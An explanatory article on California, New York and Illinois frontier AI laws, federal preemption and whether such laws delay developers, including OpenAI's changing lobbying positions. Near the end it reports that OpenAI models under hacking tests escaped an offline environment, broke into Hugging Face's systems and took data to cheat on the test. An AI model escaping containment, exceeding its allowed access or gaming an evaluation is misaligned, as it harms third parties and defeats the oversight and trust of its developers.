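# Do state frontier AI laws slow AI developers, and would federal preemption speed them up?

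## The state frontier AI laws and the meaning of drag

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. California, New York and Illinois each have one. All three require the biggest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and to report serious incidents to the state. Congress has passed no equivalent. The White House and much of the technology industry say these state laws slow American developers, and they want federal law to override them, which is called preemption. Defenders of the laws reply that the companies were already doing most of what the laws require.

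### Three laws on one template

California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report at release and notify the state of serious incidents.

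New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally harsher. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the act on 19 December 2025, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act is similar to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

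Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 1 January 2028 to meet its two heaviest duties, which are to publish a safety plan and to have an independent third party audit them every year. The audit is the main new requirement. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the rest of the act as using the same core template as the other two.

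The shared template defines harm fairly narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover harm from a biased hiring tool, for example, regardless of the scale of that harm.

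### Which companies the laws reach

Which duties a company has, if any, depends on how much computing it uses to train a model and on its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. Any company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, including the safety plan. A start-up that has raised enough money to train at that scale but sells very little would have only the lighter duties.

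Estimates differ on which developers the threshold covers, partly because they rest on outsiders' guesses about training compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, reported that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS took this to mean that the laws apply to two companies in practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number at five to eight and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also says that no existing model meets the threshold, which Epoch's estimates contradict.

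The longer list is still the better working assumption. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training done after the original run) towards the compute total. It also covers a developer once training begins on a model meant to pass the threshold. A tally of finished models with usable compute estimates will miss some of what the law covers. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since one developer can release several models.

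The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union's threshold for its most demanding duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and Epoch counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds. A developer could not avoid the American state laws by relocating. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, 2026), so a developer in Texas with customers in Manhattan has to comply.

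### The far larger body of other state AI laws

Most state AI laws do not concern frontier AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA published that analysis in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws that could be among the 131. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws California enacted that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

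The rest cover subjects such as automated hiring decisions, companion chatbots, deepfakes and privacy. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Many also bind parties other than frontier developers. A rule about automated hiring, for example, falls largely on the employer who uses the software, and it may apply to a small program that cost a few thousand dollars to build.

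This distinction matters because people often use arguments about state AI laws in general as arguments about frontier AI laws. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Under CCIA's assumptions, about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI by organizations such as banks and hospitals. The estimate does not measure how long developers such as OpenAI wait before releasing a model.

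At a panel in Washington in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, illustrated the burden of differing state rules with laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That may well be a real problem, but the three frontier laws don't create it. Schruers also worried about states adopting different definitions of AI products, but the frontier laws define their key terms almost identically.

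The two groups overlap when a frontier developer runs a consumer chatbot, because it must then also obey chatbot laws, and one of those could delay a product. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, would have put both kinds of duty in one statute. It used the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds but also required child protection plans for popular chatbots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If a rule like that delayed a product, the delay would be evidence that child-safety rules slow developers, but only weak evidence that requirements for safety plans and incident reports do.

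### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law that conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Congress preempts state law expressly by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a given matter. A court can also find preemption implied in a federal law's structure and purpose. The most common implied kind is conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws at once or the state law hinders what Congress was trying to achieve. A later edition by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) adds that courts may treat compliance with both laws as "impossible" even if the company could have avoided the conflict by not selling the product.

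Congress also decides how much state law to leave in force. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum, which overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. A guide from ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act's pollution standards as an example. Ceiling preemption prevents states from setting stricter requirements than the federal rule.

Incident-reporting deadlines illustrate the difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. If Congress enacted a 15-day deadline without specifying whether states could set shorter ones, the shorter deadlines would probably remain in force, because a developer could comply with both laws by reporting within 72 hours.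 They might not if a court found that Congress wanted one uniform rule. If the statute made its deadline a floor, the shorter state deadlines would remain in force. If it made the deadline a ceiling, the 15-day deadline would replace them. A floor therefore couldn't give a developer operating in all three states more time to report than it has now. It could only reduce duplicate paperwork, and only if the states accepted the federal report.

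The choice is still unsettled. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier models, released a summary in November 2026 under which the bill's preemption clause would become a floor. A moratorium is less targeted. It bans passing or enforcing state AI laws for a set time, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill.

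Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, but a president cannot preempt state laws alone. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and preemption needs federal law behind it, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI*. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that the order does not purport to preempt anything. Instead, it pressures states by setting up a Justice Department task force to sue them over their AI laws and by making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

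In such a lawsuit, a judge would still have to find that a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution overrides the state law. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, pointed to federal power over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce all the time, and cited a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on the sale of pork. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) records the exchange.

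### What counts as drag

Drag is the delay in training or releasing frontier models that a law causes, compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is hard to make because models come out late or in restricted form for many reasons. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June the federal government barred people who are not US citizens from using it. Neither restriction counts as drag from a state law unless that law changed someone's decision.

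A law can also raise a developer's costs without delaying a release. Suppose a developer plans 60 days of safety testing before releasing a model, and a new law requires a safety document that takes three employees 30 days to write. If they write it while their colleagues run the tests, the company pays for 90 person-days of work but still releases the model on day 60. If the law instead required the developer to wait 30 days after testing ends, complying would take almost no work, but the model would come out on day 90.

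In general, if testing takes T days, the paperwork done alongside it takes D days and the compulsory wait is W days, then the delay is

max(0, D − T) + W

and the price of the paperwork does not appear in it. Real cases are a bit messier. Large developers' release reports must summarise the results of their risk assessments, so nobody can finish the last pages until the last results are in. That could add a few days.

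A law can cause drag through four channels, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. The most visible channel is money and staff. A company with more than $500 million in revenue is unlikely to cancel a training run to cover legal costs, so this channel causes delay mainly when the scarce specialists who run the safety tests also have to do the paperwork. They can't do both at once, so D no longer runs in parallel with T.

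A law can delay a developer directly by requiring it to complete a step, or wait out a period, before it trains or releases a model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before initial training could begin. SB 53 requires a release report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a developer can publish both together. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement consists mostly of names, addresses and owners. At the federal level, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was studying an order to put powerful models through a process that would prove them safe before release, but the order issued that June made participation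 voluntary.

Fear of liability affects companies' decisions and is much harder to observe. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company might therefore delay a model to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. It might also write a vaguer plan, which would take no extra time. Brookings reports a further concern that the threshold could lead companies to keep a model just under 10^26. The public would then get a smaller model with no delay, so a study of release dates alone would miss the effect.

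The remaining source of drag is uncertainty about future rules. New York's act authorises a new office to write regulations and to consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. A developer that doesn't know what it will be required to do in 2028 may delay a commitment or leave extra room in its plans. Federal bills add to this uncertainty. A company preparing for its first Illinois audit has to decide how much to spend on a requirement that Congress might override before the audit begins.

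## Three views on state frontier laws and federal preemption

A third camp, besides the opponents and defenders of the state frontier laws, accepts the laws' duties but wants Congress to write them into one national law. Many people hold parts of more than one position, and OpenAI has argued for versions of all three since March 2025.

### The case for displacing state laws

In July 2025 President Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted that line to a House subcommittee in September, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025) sets out the case for such a standard argument by argument.

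The White House has stated this view more briefly in Trump's AI Action Plan, whose first item promises the industry freedom from "bureaucratic red tape", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the attempt to pass the moratorium that the Senate struck in July 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly defended the December 2025 executive order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trade groups have opposed individual bills. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry association, opposed SB 53.

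People on this side often run several arguments together, although the arguments rest on different facts.

The best-known argument for preemption is that companies would otherwise have to follow up to fifty different rulebooks. A company that serves the whole country has to read every state's statute, decide whether its product is covered and keep up with amendments. Even if no single law demands much, the differences between them cost money. Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills and warned of "dozens of different definitions" of terms such as "high risk" AI. He added that AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, so barriers between states make the product worse as well as more expensive. Matt Schruers of CCIA made a similar case in Washington in December 2026. Keith reported him as saying that he wanted a consistent standard that companies could follow in all 50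 states, rather than preemption "for its own sake."

Some Democratic governors have said much the same. Jared Polis of Colorado asked Congress to override the AI law he had signed, and in May 2026 he signed a lighter replacement. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried in 2025 about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", then signed the bill that CCIA had asked him to veto. About three months before she signed the RAISE Act, Kathy Hochul said that differing state rules were no "model for inspiring innovation". This looks like a collective action problem, in which each governor dislikes the patchwork but still adds to it. If so, it is a reason for Congress to step in.

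Another argument concerns large states, and it would hold even if only one state had a law. A developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas, so it will follow the strictest rule everywhere. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," Thierer told the subcommittee. This argument is his answer to defenders of state laws who call states laboratories of democracy. If every developer follows California's rule nationwide, no other state can test a lighter one for comparison.

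That argument is somewhat at odds with the complaint about fifty rulebooks, because if one state's rule governs everywhere, there is only one rulebook. The two are consistent if the strictest provisions come from different states. A developer would then have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and also pay for Illinois's audits.

The third worry is about smaller companies. Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful", meaning that only people with resources get through it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz often makes this case, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said SB 53 puts start-ups at a disadvantage. Schruers warned that some small services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), the Center for American Entrepreneurship, which lobbies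 for start-ups, objected to the Illinois audits, arguing that nobody yet has the infrastructure to carry them out credibly.

The heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, but a legislature can lower that threshold or add duties below it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems. He was discussing proposals to expand SB 53 and what would follow if the expanded duties came to cover more companies. "Teams, technology, internal policies, committees to review them" all slow development, he said, and an established company can bear them better than a new one.

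Competition with China makes all these arguments matter more. Thierer described the patchwork as "shooting ourselves in the foot" early in a technological cold war. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from rules that slowed their competitors. By this reasoning, even a short delay could matter if the American lead is also short. But this applies only if state laws cause a delay, and competition with China is no reason to think they do.

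The last argument is that laws should address the harms AI causes rather than how it is developed. Thierer would let states punish harmful uses after the fact under their existing consumer protection and civil rights laws, but would stop them from regulating how companies develop models. McCune likewise wanted states to target harmful uses and leave development alone. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, the Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53 makes developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms".

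Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners. A use-based law punishes the fraud and leaves the developer free to experiment. A model-based law requires the developer to assess beforehand whether its model could help with such crimes, and does not regulate the chatbot's ordinary users. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that each side claims its approach helps innovation. Advocates of use-based rules mean innovation by developers, while advocates of model-based rules mean innovation by the hospitals and banks that adopt AI. Carnegie added that use-based rules can be just as onerous as model-based ones, and often much more so.

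Thierer also doubts that states can competently judge frontier models, because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He wants Congress to expressly preempt state laws on frontier labs and models. Oversight would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models. He was open to new federal transparency requirements, so his objection to SB 53 is at least partly that it is a state law.

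### The case that the laws cost little, or are worth the cost

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, says the law focuses on transparency and does not impede development. He thinks it would make a good national standard. He objects to the federal government declining to act while telling the states not to act either. "That is absurd, and it's actually outrageous," he told a conference in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also conceded that it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month.

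People who expect little delay usually argue that the large developers already did most of what SB 53 requires. Brookings wrote that much of the law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and writes up the results would only have to bring that write-up in line with the law. Brookings also thought the law would make competition fairer, because a company that keeps an expensive promise would no longer have to worry about a rival quietly dropping the same promise.

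SB 53 is also milder than SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on what California should do instead. Their report became the basis for SB 53 and contains the most developed argument on this side.

### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that anyone regulating a new technology faces. Legislators don't know how dangerous frontier models are or which precautions work. The companies know more, but they choose what to publish. A state that regulates early may lock in useless rules, while a state that waits for proof may get it only when a disaster happens. In November 2026, Carnegie researchers called this the "evidence dilemma".

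The report proposed early policies that would produce evidence for later ones. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to publish what they are doing, and gives outsiders ways to check. SB 53 follows this approach fairly closely.

Suppose a developer writes in its safety plan that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons and hold back any model scoring above a certain level. Because the plan is public, independent scientists can judge whether the test is any good. The developer must follow the plan, so the attorney general can seek a penalty if it skips the test. An employee who reports the omission is legally protected from retaliation. If something goes badly wrong, the developer has to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. After a few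 years, legislators should have a better idea of which precautions failed and which were never needed.

This argument responds directly to the Chamber of Progress, because the law is partly supposed to help find out whether a risk is hypothetical. It also explains why people on this side dislike a moratorium so much. Unless a federal disclosure rule takes over, legislators will know no more when a ban on state laws ends than they did when it began.

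This argument is in some tension with the claim that the laws add little. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and described "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. A disclosure law produces new evidence only if companies weren't already publishing everything useful, and in that case complying takes at least some new work. Defenders can hold both claims if companies were already doing most of the tests and the law mainly changes whether outsiders learn about them and whether companies can stop doing them. That seems plausible, but it needs to be shown for each duty the laws impose.

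The California report did not endorse any bill. It said states could pioneer new policies while working towards harmonisation, and it conceded that harmonisation was "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

Singer also led the Carnegie follow-up. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that California's experience could give the federal government evidence for its own policy. They wanted policy to go beyond SB 53, with more capacity to evaluate models, fuller incident reports to government, and some response to the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research. Several contributors have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the original working group, is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.

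### Privacy advocates, state legislators and critics who want more

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, defends state laws for different reasons. Its executive director, Alan Butler, has argued since December 2025 that the administration has no power to preempt state law without Congress. EPIC dismissed the White House's March 2026 framework as "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Much of EPIC's work concerns privacy, discrimination and consumer harm, and its case for state laws doesn't depend on how long developers take to write safety plans.

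Butler is open to a federal law. At the December 2026 panel with Schruers, he said Congress should match the strongest protections any state has adopted. He thought a strong enough federal law could set a common standard, and the ordinary rule that federal law overrides directly conflicting state laws would handle any remaining conflicts. Companies would then face nearly uniform rules, at the level of the strictest state.

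Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, sat on the same panel. According to Keith, he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill with duties much like California's, including published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a proposal to suspend state rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He worries that the risks will change while states are barred from responding and Congress fails to act.

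Others think the state laws are too weak. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of the AI policy group Fathom, described the three transparency laws as progress but argued that the public still relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. It called for independent organisations to verify those disclosures. California's statute is open to this criticism because, unlike Illinois's, it doesn't require audits. Wiener's 2024 bill included an audit requirement, which he predicts could return under the next governor.

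In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026), who writes for the think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory federal process to decide whether each frontier model is safe enough to release. He defends it by comparison with other products that the government checks before they reach the public. For someone with this view, delaying a release is not a strong objection to a law, because a law that never delayed one might have little effect.

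### The case for one national law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to turn the shared parts of this argument into legislation. They circulated a draft in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The draft would have imposed federal transparency and audit duties on frontier developers and temporarily barred state laws regulating model development. States would have kept their consumer protection and product liability laws. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, said the draft aimed to avoid fragmented regulation and keep oversight with CAISI.

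Supporters of this arrangement agree with one camp that developers should publish safety plans and report incidents, and with the other that one regulator with classified information can judge those plans better than several regulators without it. Someone who thinks SB 53 imposes almost no burden can still see little point in making developers file similar documents in three states, or in a dozen.

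Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while it was still a bill, but said it would prefer federal rules. It also supported the Illinois law. Supporting state laws is consistent with preferring a federal statute if a company doesn't expect one soon.

At least some conservatives, who are usually wary of regulation, support mandated transparency. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026.

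Advocates of a national law disagree about what the states should give up for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow no preemption of frontier laws until a federal bill meets a list of minimum conditions, including independent checks that the government must initially carry out itself. Even then, it would keep preemption narrow. Trahan has also moved toward this position. According to her November 2026 summary, the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws survive. Schruers wants a single standard, which a federal minimum would not guarantee because states could exceed it.

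### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI has changed its position more than any other large developer. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025, it urged the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

On 12 August 2025, with SB 53 before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) published a letter to Newsom that compared a patchwork of state rules to tangling the aerospace industry in red tape during the Space Race. The company also warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if the developer had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had joined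 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In the same letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". So the company was prepared to accept such requirements, at least from the EU, but objected to having to meet them again for California, perhaps in a slightly different form.

OpenAI seems to have resisted SB 53, though accounts differ on how far it opposed the bill. The letter never named the bill, and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, concluded in *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* that "change of emphasis" describes what followed better than a formal withdrawal of opposition. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company lobbied against the legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, publicly criticised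 California's approach and argued that national rules had served the country better in railways, aviation and the internet. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that worked on the bill, says the company consistently tried to weaken it. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin over that work.

Calvin also says OpenAI weakened New York's law, mainly by pressing Hochul to bring it into line with California's. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026) reports his account and notes that a group of political committees partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million to defeat the New York act's lead sponsor in his run for Congress.

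The change became visible in Illinois. In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a state bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. The bill would have protected only developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). By mid-May, OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision. It and Anthropic endorsed the much stronger SB 315 (Capitol Fax, 2026, *It's just a bill*).

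Illinois's SB 315 required the annual audits that California and New York had left out of their laws. Calvin told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. He said the company's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", while its approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

Lehane calls the new approach "reverse federalism". He wants large states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard in practice, which Congress can then write into federal law. In ordinary preemption, Congress writes the rule first and the states give way. He told Politico he chose this approach because California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI regardless of what OpenAI wanted, and the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He modelled the plan on data privacy,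 where industry lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to act. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they didn't let individuals sue. Lehane said that this time OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, which would help reassure a public that was turning against AI.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify the California, New York and Illinois approach, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank. The following month Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should copy three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against adding much else, and said they should leave national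 security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Otherwise, he argued, the country would get "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws that diverted developers' resources from safety work.

Lehane also complained that the federal government was testing new models before it had finished writing the framework for those tests, and he wanted the process to be consistent and repeatable. Moving oversight to the federal level wouldn't by itself give developers a predictable schedule.

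In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. According to Diario TI's account of the company's preliminary findings, the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. California's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

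On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin reported that it was the first major lab to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

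This duty differed in kind from those OpenAI had endorsed before. A company can publish a transparency report on the day it releases a model, but monitoring has to operate while the company is still building the model. OpenAI knew this was expensive because it had tightened its own security after the incident, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required meaningful amounts of computing power.

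The proposal would affect developers unequally. OpenAI had already adopted many of these safeguards, so a law requiring them would take it little extra time. A competitor without them might have to stop and build them. Kimura told Fortune that the result could be a regulatory "moat" around established companies, but also that the protections might well be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

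By September OpenAI had gone further. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted. OpenAI also endorsed four more California bills, covering independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and gene synthesis. It said it had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Newsom signed the assessor and auditor bills the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

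This is hard to reconcile with Lehane's July warning about states adding to the core template. He addressed this in one sentence, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". That may be right, but a standard is harder to keep uniform when several legislatures keep raising it.

OpenAI asked for a single standard throughout, but it changed its position on how demanding that standard could be and whether state laws could be the starting point for it. The change could be a response to more dangerous models, or the strategy of a company that expects regulation and wants to shape it. The public record supports both readings. Either way, OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence that the laws don't slow developers, because a company might accept some delay for the sake of public trust or because its competitors would be delayed more.

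### What the disagreement turns on

The dispute is partly about values, since people who agree that a law will delay a model by a month can still disagree about whether the extra safety is worth it. But the camps also make different predictions, which can be checked.

The most basic disagreement is over what the duties delay. To show a direct delay, opponents would need to identify a step that a company must finish before it can train or release a model.

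They also disagree about how much compliance costs and who pays. Brookings's point about existing practice implies that compliance should add little to a large developer's costs. Thierer and Andreessen Horowitz expect the costs to fall hardest on newer companies. That would be surprising under laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, unless indirect costs reach smaller companies.

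Training and release schedules offer a more direct test, since California's law has been in force since January 2026. If the law slowed developers, releases should have slipped because of it, or companies should have changed their plans to avoid it. A delay OpenAI imposed on itself after its models hacked another company wouldn't count as evidence that the law slowed developers.

Opponents of state laws rely more than defenders on predictions about future laws, because the three nearly identical laws are a poor example of a patchwork. Much of the case for preemption therefore depends on whether states will add stricter or conflicting rules. Reverse federalism assumes that states will mostly copy one another, but OpenAI's own requests to California make that less certain.

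Finally, the sides disagree about what preemption would remove. If Congress replaced the state duties with federal copies, developers would avoid duplicate work but still have to do the rest. If it blocked state laws without replacing them, the statutory duties would disappear, but a company that had signed the European code would still have similar ones. Preemption can speed up a release only if it removes a duty that was delaying that release.

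## What the laws require, and when in a model's training and release

Developers can train and release models in California, New York and Illinois without state approval. But New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to register before it works on a frontier model there, and all three states require a published report by the time of release. A developer's safety plan can also delay a release if it promises to hold back a model under certain conditions, because the laws make that promise binding.

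### Before training

SB 53 doesn't require developers to file anything when they start a training run, but from then on a large frontier developer must have a frontier AI framework on its website. The AGORA database's copy of the statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the capability levels at which the developer thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies above those levels, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to copy the model.

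The statute lets the developer set the capability levels and choose the tests, and no official has to approve the framework before it takes effect.

New York's law covers the same ten subjects as California's, in slightly stricter wording. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A developer with a thin California framework might therefore need a fuller one for New York.

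New York also requires a filing and a payment before training. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the state code, forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names and offices and three people who will answer the state's questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the model changes owner.

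The state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its registration portal is open, and the department wants large developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

On paper, this is the New York law's strongest restraint because it is the only provision that forbids training. But a company that knows who owns it should be able to comply fairly easily, and the penalty specific to this provision is small. The penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a developer that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general might also argue that an unfiled statement is a document the developer failed to "transmit", which would trigger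 the act's million-dollar penalties, but the text doesn't settle that question. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the law would be enforced against unregistered companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

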